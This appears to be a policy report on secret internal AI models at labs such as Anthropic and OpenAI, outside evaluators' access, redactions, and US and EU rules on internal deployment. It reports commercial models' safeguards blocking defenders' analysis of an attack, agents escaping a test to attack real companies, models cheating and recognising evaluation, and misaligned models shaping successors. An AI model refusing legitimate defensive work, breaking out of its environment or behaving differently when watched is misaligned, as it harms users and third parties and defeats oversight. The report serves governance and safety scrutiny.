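A gap can also protect people. If a lab builds a model that is unusually good at hacking, it can let defenders use the model before attackers have anything similar, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Many other digital services rely on software from the large companies in Anthropic's programme (Fortune, 2026), so those companies' repairs can protect people who never use the model. Delaney and Acharya otherwise warn about hidden models, but they support this use of the delay, which they call an "adaptation buffer".

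Holding a model back also keeps it from people who would misuse it, which is the strongest reason not to treat release as the solution to secrecy. The July agents attacked real companies while trying to pass a test, and a criminal with the same model could choose the targets. A lab can close a customer's account, but it may not notice the misuse in time. Once it has published a model's parameters, it can't take them back.

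Withholding a model may also slow a race between labs, because rivals can't train their own models on its outputs. If they fall further behind, the leader may feel less pressure to hurry and can spend longer on safety. But a rival that suspects a hidden lead may hurry more. There is little evidence on which effect is larger.

If a model turns out to be less dangerous than the lab feared, a short delay in releasing it may have done little harm. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared a wave of misinformation. The fear proved overblown, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. The episode also shows that labs can misjudge their own models, which is a reason to let outsiders check future claims that a model is too dangerous to release.

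By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues against developing advanced AI in secret. He fears that secrecy leaves the problem of controlling it to a few people in one company and gives them too much power. According to Portfolio, he says several former colleagues have privately told him of their worries since the Hugging Face breach. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, responded to the attack by saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on open models, but its experience supports part of his argument. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards.

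Anthropic's position is that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The clearest example is the July breach of Hugging Face, which involved a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

Holding a model back therefore protects well against misuse by outsiders, but poorly against misuse by insiders or harm from the model itself. A lab can also hold a model back without keeping it secret. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on the day it restricted access, so the public knew roughly what the model could do but couldn't use it.

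### Which harms need a gap?

One way to find out how much a harm depends on the gap is to keep the model's capability the same and change only who can use it or who knows about it. The table compares two alternatives to a secret internal model.

| Harm | The lab releases the model at once | The lab keeps the model but discloses what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break out during a test | Remains, since tests come before release | Remains, but victims can identify the source sooner |
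| A misaligned model shapes its successors | Remains, though more people might spot the problem | Remains, though outsiders can press for checks |
| A few people hold unmatched power | Shrinks, but the lab still has more chips | Remains, but is easier to detect |
| Society has no time to prepare | Remains in part, because everyone gets the danger at once | Shrinks |
| A state steals or sabotages the model | Remains, unless the lab publishes the parameters | Could shrink or grow |
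| Outside safety research is out of date | Shrinks | Shrinks only if researchers also get access |
| Outsiders misuse the model | Grows | Stays limited |

The risk of a small group gaining unmatched power depends most directly on the gap. If rivals and governments had equally good models, the group would find it much harder to overpower them or act unseen. The gap would also contribute to safety research becoming outdated, though slow studies and fast AI progress would leave researchers behind even without it.

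Misalignment can occur without a capability gap, since a lab could train a flawed model and use it to build the next one even if everyone had a copy. Secrecy makes harm more likely because fewer people might notice the flaw, but release would give more people access to the flawed model.

How much an advance surprises outsiders depends more on what they know than on what they can use. It also depends on how fast AI progresses. If a lab progressed twice as fast as before and released every model immediately, there would be no gap between its internal and public models, but society would still have half as long to adjust to each advance.

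The July breach required only a capable model and a weak test environment. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. When they do, a similar accident could happen at a company without a capability lead.

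## Who outside the labs can see what internal models can do?

Outsiders usually learn about an unreleased model when its developer chooses to tell them, which can take years. The public seems not to have known about Anthropic's unreleased model from 2022 until METR listed it in November 2026. Some outsiders see far more than others. A customer can read what Anthropic publishes about its models, while six METR employees now have office space at the company. But the lab nearly always decides what outsiders see, and often what they may publish.

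### What the labs publish

A lab publishes a model's system card at release, so outsiders can't use it to learn about the model while only staff have access. Anthropic's risk reports, which the company expects to publish every three to six months, partly solve this problem. *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current version of Anthropic's safety framework. It assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that run only internally, and discusses safeguards as well as capabilities.

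For each danger it considers, Anthropic assesses both the risk its own models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The difference between the two should shrink as a lab pulls ahead, because no other developer's models would yet pose the same danger.

Regular reports can still miss months of progress. The August report, published on 14 August, covered models that existed on 15 July. With six months between reports and a month to prepare each one, a model that staff start using just after the cut-off could go unmentioned for seven months. A lab progressing at 30 ECI points a year would gain 17.5 points in that time. Model 3 finished training after the July cut-off, and the public heard about it from METR, not from Anthropic.

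Anthropic also writes the reports itself and chooses what to leave out. The February report has a fully redacted appendix. Zvi was sceptical of the reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, because it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. His praise depends on the company not having silently omitted the worst of it.

METR could compare the August report with a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. Publicly, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than two, which was accurate but would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.3. Privately, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures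 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Other company figures are hard to interpret because outsiders can't see how the company produced them. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic announced that in May Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. To judge that figure, a reader would need to see the tasks and know who decided what counted as success. When Anthropic published its staff's estimate that AI made them four times as productive, Redwood Research had to ask whether the company as an institution believed the estimate.

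### METR's three kinds of access

METR has reviewed a lab's written case, tested its models and studied its internal data. Each kind of access lets it check different things.

Reviewing a written case requires the least access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what was hidden from other readers. METR later reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, using some non-public material it received for that review and some from a previous one. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reused material included five passages missing from a public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

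Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. METR decided that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides objecting to the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, before automating all of it.

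METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in the report. METR had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release. Outsiders can't gather that second kind of evidence about a model that stays inside the lab. The review also seems to have had some effect, because METR published a second version of it to match changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

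During METR's pilot, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could use in a public report.

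The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR called this a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval. But the companies kept other ways to influence the result:

- Until a company approved its non-public information for publication, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether the four companies in the report were the only ones that started.
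- Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It did this to notify them, not to ask for approval, but it made small edits in response to their comments.

METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended. By then Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview.

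For its November study of Anthropic, METR worked from the company's internal data and interviews. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to unreleased models. METR got most of the information it requested, but thezvi quotes it as saying that Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases because it was too sensitive, and that the interviews excluded some topics. Two of Anthropic's leading experts on measuring acceleration spent a lot of time collecting data for METR and commenting on its analysis. Their help made the study possible, but it also meant that METR relied partly on Anthropic's own specialists to interpret the company's data.

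The data included the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. METR could use those dates to put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which outsiders without them can't do. METR published its findings on 5 November, only a week after the study ended.

The pilot was better suited to showing what internal models could do, and the November study to showing how fast they were improving. A full account of the gap between internal and public models would need to cover both capabilities and rate of improvement at once, for internal models that outsiders can compare with public ones.

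### The argument over redactions

Before publication, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November study. METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

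Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would give others "a roadmap" and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing, according to ETV Bharat.

METR replied that the public now had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. It reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

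Anthropic's argument is strongest for training methods, since a rival that learned about a better one could use it. It is weaker for results. The redactions also limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates of acceleration, which wouldn't tell a rival how to achieve the same speedup. But if rivals learned which part of the work had sped up most, they would know where to look for similar gains. Outsiders can't judge how much of the missing material would have helped a competitor. They also can't tell whether safety or commercial secrecy mattered more to Anthropic, because both were reasons to publish less.

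Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more general case for publishing the evidence. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on an expert's verdict alone. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that someone could verify. Researchers therefore need to see the evidence to debate what it means and develop standards. Cotra works at METR but gave her own views, six weeks before her colleagues' study came out.

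The study supports her argument, because even METR's team did not fully agree on how much Anthropic had accelerated. After reading her colleagues' report, Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework, according to thezvi. Someone who disagreed with her would lack most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

A lab could also show the full report to a second evaluator or a government institute, which could check METR's reasoning while rivals still saw only the redacted version. The public would then have two expert judgements to rely on, though it still couldn't examine the evidence.

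### Evaluators with desks at the lab

In September Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading labs, and Sam Altman said he also supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

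Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

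METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
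- METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as promising to describe the limits of its access in its report.

On paper, these terms are better than those of the November study, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. Anthropic can now require only "narrowly defined" redactions, and UA.News says the permitted categories include customer data, privileged information and details of architecture. It isn't clear whether they also include information about what drives a speedup in research, the subject of the November dispute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power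 and training as something the company can't share publicly. If Anthropic can still redact such information, METR's embedded team could learn much more than the November team did but be able to publish little more. McCandlish described the November study as separate from the embedded programme, so that study can't show how the new terms work in practice.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks this comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects Anthropic's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* also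 quotes John Strand, who owns another security company and called the announcement "the best news I've seen all week". Krell welcomed the access too, and objected only to treating six people as a full audit.

Anthropic and OpenAI also select their own evaluators, whereas a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't choose a different one.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced who its embedded evaluators will be or what they may publish. The closest it has come is allowing the short outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

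### Governments, auditors, legislators and employees

Government institutes can get access to models that customers can't use. For example, AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with US models without safeguards. Officials can also act on what they learn, as the US government did when it asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6.

But pre-release testing is of little use for a model the lab never plans to release. Little is public about how often either institute sees a model such as Anthropic's Model 2. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model can already do harm then or during a lab's own tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him as saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The July breach, which happened during a test, supports his argument.

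CAISI's legal position has also been weak. In October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* proposed that Congress formally authorise it as part of a wider deal on AI law. Governments may also learn some things through METR, which, according to its *Featured Research*, works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's agreements with the labs presumably limit what it can pass on.

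An auditor checks claims against a standard. Financial auditors can do this for a lab's spending, but spending doesn't show what the models can do. Cotra's objection applies to claims about capability or safety, because there is no agreed standard to audit them against. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to run model evaluations and test whether models behave as intended. That is closer to METR's work than to a financial audit.

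Legislators can demand documents without a lab's permission. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supported the idea and thought Congress should ask for METR's full report. But a company can contest a subpoena, and a committee has to know what to ask for, which is harder when its members rarely use the technology. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) observed that the clearest advances of 2025 were in coding agents, which most policymakers and journalists never use.

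Employees see the most of what internal models can do, but they have the least protection. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills and gave the public its broadest warning about unreleased models. No lab could redact what they said, but readers can't check their claims because the sources are anonymous.

The table compares these observers. The entries for METR show what its various agreements allowed.

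| Observer | What they can see | Who permits it | How soon | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of Anthropic's risk reports | What Anthropic chooses to print about its models, including internal ones | Anthropic | Every 3 to 6 months | Anything they like |
| Testers before a release | The model, often with limits on use | The lab | Days or weeks before release | Depends on the agreement |
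| METR, review of the February report | The report and some non-public material | Anthropic | About 3 months after the report | Its verdict |
| METR, pilot with four labs | The best internal models, their reasoning and some company data | Each lab, which could leave silently | 9 weeks after the assessment ended | Its own report, but non-public facts only with approval |
| METR, November study | Scores, internal data and interviews, but not the models | Anthropic | 1 week after the study ended | Its conclusions, minus anything non-public that Anthropic removed |
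| METR, embedded team | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Anthropic | While the work is going on | Its findings, minus narrow redactions that it can dispute |
| SecureBio | Material on one chapter of a report | Anthropic | After Anthropic writes the chapter | Only what Anthropic approves |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | Some models before release, at times without safeguards | Usually the lab | Usually shortly before release | Some test results |
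| Auditors | Records behind the claims they check | The lab that hires them | Usually after the period in question | Usually a verdict without the evidence |
| Legislators | Public information, briefings and documents they demand | Nobody, if they use a subpoena | Often after press reports | Much of what they obtain |
| Employees who speak out | Whatever they see at work | Nobody | At any time | Anything, at legal and professional risk |

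### Why good access may not be enough

Even an evaluator who can use the best internal model needs a way to measure its abilities, and Anthropic's most concrete tests had become too easy by the time of Model 2. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and a better one solves 99, the difference is about as large as the random variation expected with so few tasks, so the evaluator can't be sure that the second model is better.

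Harder tests can be expensive. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a hacking benchmark. It would use serious, unpublished software flaws, and Canal would have to buy information about them, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. He told Axios that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, and it would lose value as the flaws became known.

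Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says that models also cheat more as they improve, and that they learn to recognise when someone is testing them. So an evaluator has to work out how a model would behave if it thought nobody was watching. Access to the model's unedited reasoning helps, but less so if newer models reveal less of their reasoning.

Evaluators also have less time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection with capped usage, so they can't run long or thorough tests. Short testing windows matter more as agents improve, because even one test of an agent that works for days takes days. METR's embedded team avoids the short window because its access doesn't depend on a release date.

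Chan thinks the short windows and usage limits exist because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose to give access, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". METR describes similar pressure. In the pilot, it let companies leave silently, partly to protect its working relationships, and it challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its main question. That doesn't mean it softened its conclusions, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports more than once, but reports like these probably leave out some minor criticism.

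Money is a smaller but not negligible concern. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Avoiding dependence on a lab's models is harder when those models are among the best tools for the work.

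Labs have reason to be cautious because an evaluator that knows the secrets of several labs is an attractive target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its security spending.

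Securities law can also delay disclosure. In the US, a company selling shares to the public has to be careful about statements that investors could take as promotion, which is why Zvi thought Anthropic might have to delay any pretraining figures. METR still published two reports about Anthropic in the month of the share sale, so outside evaluators may be able to speak when the company is reluctant to. Going public could also make Anthropic more cautious about what it shares with evaluators, because unpublished news about a model's abilities could now move its share price.

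### What outsiders can infer

People without special access can still look for signs of a large internal lead. A sign is more useful the more likely it is to appear when the lead is large than when it is small. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a large lead and a small lead are equally likely. Seeing a sign that is three times as likely with a large lead should raise their probability of a large lead from 50% to 75%.

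Computing power alone is a weak sign of how capable a lab's internal models are, because labs buy more of it whether or not they are pulling ahead. Forecasting AI Futures guessed that training Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations, based on Anthropic's total supply of chips, but could not find reliable estimates for recent models to compare it with. The guess was roughly in line with the long-term trend, so it would not have shown that the model was unusually capable. Even exact figures for training compute would not have shown the acceleration at Anthropic, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

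Spending on research agents would be more informative. If a lab suddenly gives a much larger share of its chips to agents working on its own research, it probably expects the agents to be worth it. METR saw how Anthropic's spending on agents had changed over time. The company's public accounts don't show that change because they combine internal use with research and training.

A high price can be a sign that a model is large, as it was for Mythos Preview. But a lab that is short of chips may also charge more for the same model, and a model that isn't for sale has no price. Revenue doesn't reflect what staff use either, only what customers buy.

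Outsiders can also extrapolate from a few published scores, but the results vary widely. Todd used Anthropic's ECI score for Mythos Preview to estimate a time horizon of around 40 hours. Forecasting AI Futures also started from an ECI score and estimated 87 hours. The longest task in METR's test suite takes a person about 30 hours, so the tests could not confirm either estimate.

Ordinary use of public models is an even poorer guide. Transformer wrote in December 2025, citing The Information, that OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. If most people can't see the difference between two public models, they are unlikely to suspect a large gap between a public model and one they have never used.

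Sudden scientific results are probably the best of these signs. A lab with only the public model would be much less likely to prove something mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But as with the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, outsiders also need to know which model did the work, how many agents the lab ran and how much experts contributed. Labs can also keep results secret, so a few months without announcements isn't good evidence that the gap is small.

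## Which rules reach unreleased models, and what else is proposed?

A law can require a lab to tell outsiders about an unreleased model, but only if the law applies before release. Legislators can attach duties to training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Most duties in the first laws on frontier AI begin at release. California and New York also regulate internal use, and it is unclear whether the European Union does.

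*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. The table sorts the main duties by when they begin.

| Law | Status | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | No registration | Risk assessments, confidential quarterly summaries, incident reports | Public transparency report |
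| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developer must register | Nearly the same as California | Public transparency report |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models in effect since August 2025 | Risk assessment during development, if the Act covers the model | Disputed | Detailed report on the model |
| US federal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Developer must hand over code, data and parameters on request | Same, but with no way to enforce it | Ban on releasing a model that doesn't comply |

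### California and New York

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a lab owes the public a transparency report only when outsiders get the model. But the law also gives "large frontier developers" several duties that apply to models only their staff use:

- The developer's published safety framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting round human oversight (section 22757.12(a)(10)).
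- The developer must review its assessments as part of any decision to use a model "extensively internally" (section 22757.12(a)(4)).
- Every quarter it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use (section 22757.12(d)).
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and note whether the incident involved internal use (section 22757.13).

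New York's law has nearly identical provisions but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports. It also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew every two years. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers had to begin registering in November, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

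These laws should narrow the knowledge gap for governments more than for the public. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily by August, so California should have since received a summary that took this use into account. The summary is confidential, so the public can't read it.

The incident deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 19–20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. If the breach counted as a critical safety incident and the deadlines ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it under California's rule and until 23 July under New York's. The rules would have helped only if they had also required OpenAI to report the warning signs it saw in May and June.

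SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

### Does the EU's AI Act apply inside a lab?

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which combine a model with the software and tools that make it usable. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal deployment and considers the question unsettled.

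It is easier to argue that the Act covers systems. Under Article 2(1)(a), it applies to providers that put a system into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying the system "for own use". A lab that gives a research agent to staff in a European office has arguably done that. Articles 2(1)(b) and (c) could also cover organisations established in the EU that use a system, and companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output.

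It is harder to argue that the Act covers an internal model. For models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market, which a lab hasn't done if it uses the model only internally. Supporters of coverage rely on Recital 97, which states that when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, because staff nearly always use a model with tools and access to other software. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves, so this argument is weaker than one based on an article.

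Two exemptions could keep unreleased models outside the rules. One, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. A lab could argue that its internal model is still in development. The counterargument is that the exemption ends once staff rely on the model for real work, because the lab has then put it into service.

Article 2(6) is a more serious obstacle because it exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A lab could claim that an agent built only to do AI research fits that description. Kwon and Casper answer that the exemption covers scientific tools, such as models that researchers deliberately make flawed to study them, and not systems that speed up work on a commercial product. That is a sensible reading of the exemption's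 purpose, but the boundary is untested. The Act therefore covers a general office assistant more clearly than an automated researcher, the type of system that matters most for the internal-public gap.

Even if the Act applies, regulators might learn little. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires them to assess risk throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, but its detailed Model Reports are due when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the lab would seem to owe the detailed report too.

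### Three gaps, tested on one model

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that these laws share: unclear scope, assessments at fixed times, and regulators who don't know which models exist. Each would affect a hypothetical model that a lab trains in San Francisco, uses from 1 March to write training code and run experiments, and never releases. The lab updates the model every week and improves it at a rate of 30 ECI points a year.

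In March ten engineers try the model, and by June hundreds of staff are running thousands of copies. At some point the use becomes "extensive", but neither California nor New York defines the word by users, hours, computing power or how much the lab relies on the results. The lab could plausibly deny extensive use in April, when the model might already be speeding up research, but could hardly deny it by June. New York's law would apply only if the lab also developed or operated the model there. In the EU, the lab would cite the research exemption. The federal bill would require the lab to cooperate with regulators, but its only sanction is a ban on release, which wouldn't deter a lab that has no plans to release the model.

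Each weekly update adds about 0.6 points, which is less than the margin of error on a typical score. After a quarter, the model is 7.5 points better, which would have taken half a year at the earlier rate of 15 points a year. The state laws let the developer decide which changes are big enough to require new disclosures, and the EU's Code relies on the provider to judge whether a change has "materially undermined" its safety case. The lab could therefore honestly conclude every week that nothing important had changed. Its quarterly summary would still be due, so this weakness delays disclosure by up to three months but doesn't prevent it.

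**Information.** California has no register of developers. Officials would learn from New York's register that the lab exists, but not that it has this model. Under the federal bill, officials could demand the model's parameters, but they would first need to know that the model exists. Users, researchers and journalists report problems with released models, but officials get no such clues about an internal one. Neither state has a way to verify the lab's summary when it arrives, because the law requires summaries and not the test results behind them. The summary might describe the risk of catastrophe accurately but omit that the lab's research had doubled in speed.

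If a lab wants to hide something, the lack of information is the most serious of the three problems, because officials can't enforce a definition or a deadline for a model they don't know exists. The undefined word "extensively" probably matters more when a lab acts in good faith. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as work the company depends on, rather than on whether the company calls that work research. Officials would still have to rely on the lab to describe the work truthfully.

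### What the labs have promised

On 29 September, Donald Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could in principle examine a model that only staff use, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

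The labs' own safety frameworks address AI research more directly, and several include a threshold for AI that speeds it up, though the wording varies. One company's test, quoted by Pistillo, is whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In Anthropic's earlier framework, the test was whether a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher".

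According to Zinner, Anthropic can meet the threshold in its current Responsible Scaling Policy in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would "at baseline". The baseline takes into account the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

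According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed this "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her colleagues at METR called that only plausible for the July models, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking those models had not crossed it.

The answer could depend on the baseline. Anthropic's pace has about doubled compared with the earlier period, but METR's estimates also imply that it is only about 1.7 times what it would be without the added help from AI. If the overall acceleration were threefold, the top of METR's range, the second ratio would be about 2.1. The evidence is consistent with Cotra's view but doesn't establish it.

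On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact, and on 2 November it added that this had happened before. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing the next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This is compatible with the system card, which assessed only one model.

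Counting expectations is sensible, since by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is months old. But it also makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic has not published which models it expects, how much faster they would make its research, or when.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to stop when the threshold is crossed, but it does call for recording critical development work and using AI to watch for threats from staff and from the models, an approach the company calls "eyes on everything". The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have the goals it intended. An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be sure of safety, a pledge the company dropped in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to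 avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't promise to follow them alone.

Other companies' frameworks leave at least as much to the company's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve providers, found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Many promised to develop safeguards without specifying them. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might notice if a research team ignored the company's framework.

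A company can also keep its main policy separate from the framework it writes to comply with the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, that the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Calvin says the weaker document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a lab can meet SB 53's requirement to describe how it manages the risks of internal use while committing itself to little.

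### Disclosing more about internal models

SB 53 and the EU's Code don't specify exactly what a lab should reveal about the models its staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Its definition of internal deployment includes any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as generating training data or running evaluations, even if customers can also use it. A public model would therefore count if the lab gives it extra permissions internally.

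The table takes five of their proposed disclosures and compares what each would tell the public with what it might tell a rival.

| Disclosure | What the public would learn | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models' scores on research benchmarks | Roughly how large the capability gap is | How far behind it is |
| Share of computing power for running models that goes to internal ones | How heavily the lab relies on its private tools | Where the lab is investing |
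| How long agents work without human direction | How much could go wrong before anyone intervenes | How much work it could hand over to agents |
| Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Whether people are likely to catch a flaw before the next model inherits it | Little about the lab's methods |
| Which tasks the models do | Whether they help build their successors | Which parts of the work are worth automating |

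None of the five would give a rival a training method. The share of computing power is probably the most useful for judging acceleration, because it would still be informative if every model scored near 100% on the benchmarks. It is also among the most sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automated research.

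They would address this by giving the public averages or summaries and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the details in confidence. A lab could also tell regulators about a new family of models first and the public after a short delay. They suggest reporting new benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Under that rule, the public could have heard about Anthropic's Model 3 around the time it finished training in August or September, instead of from METR in November.

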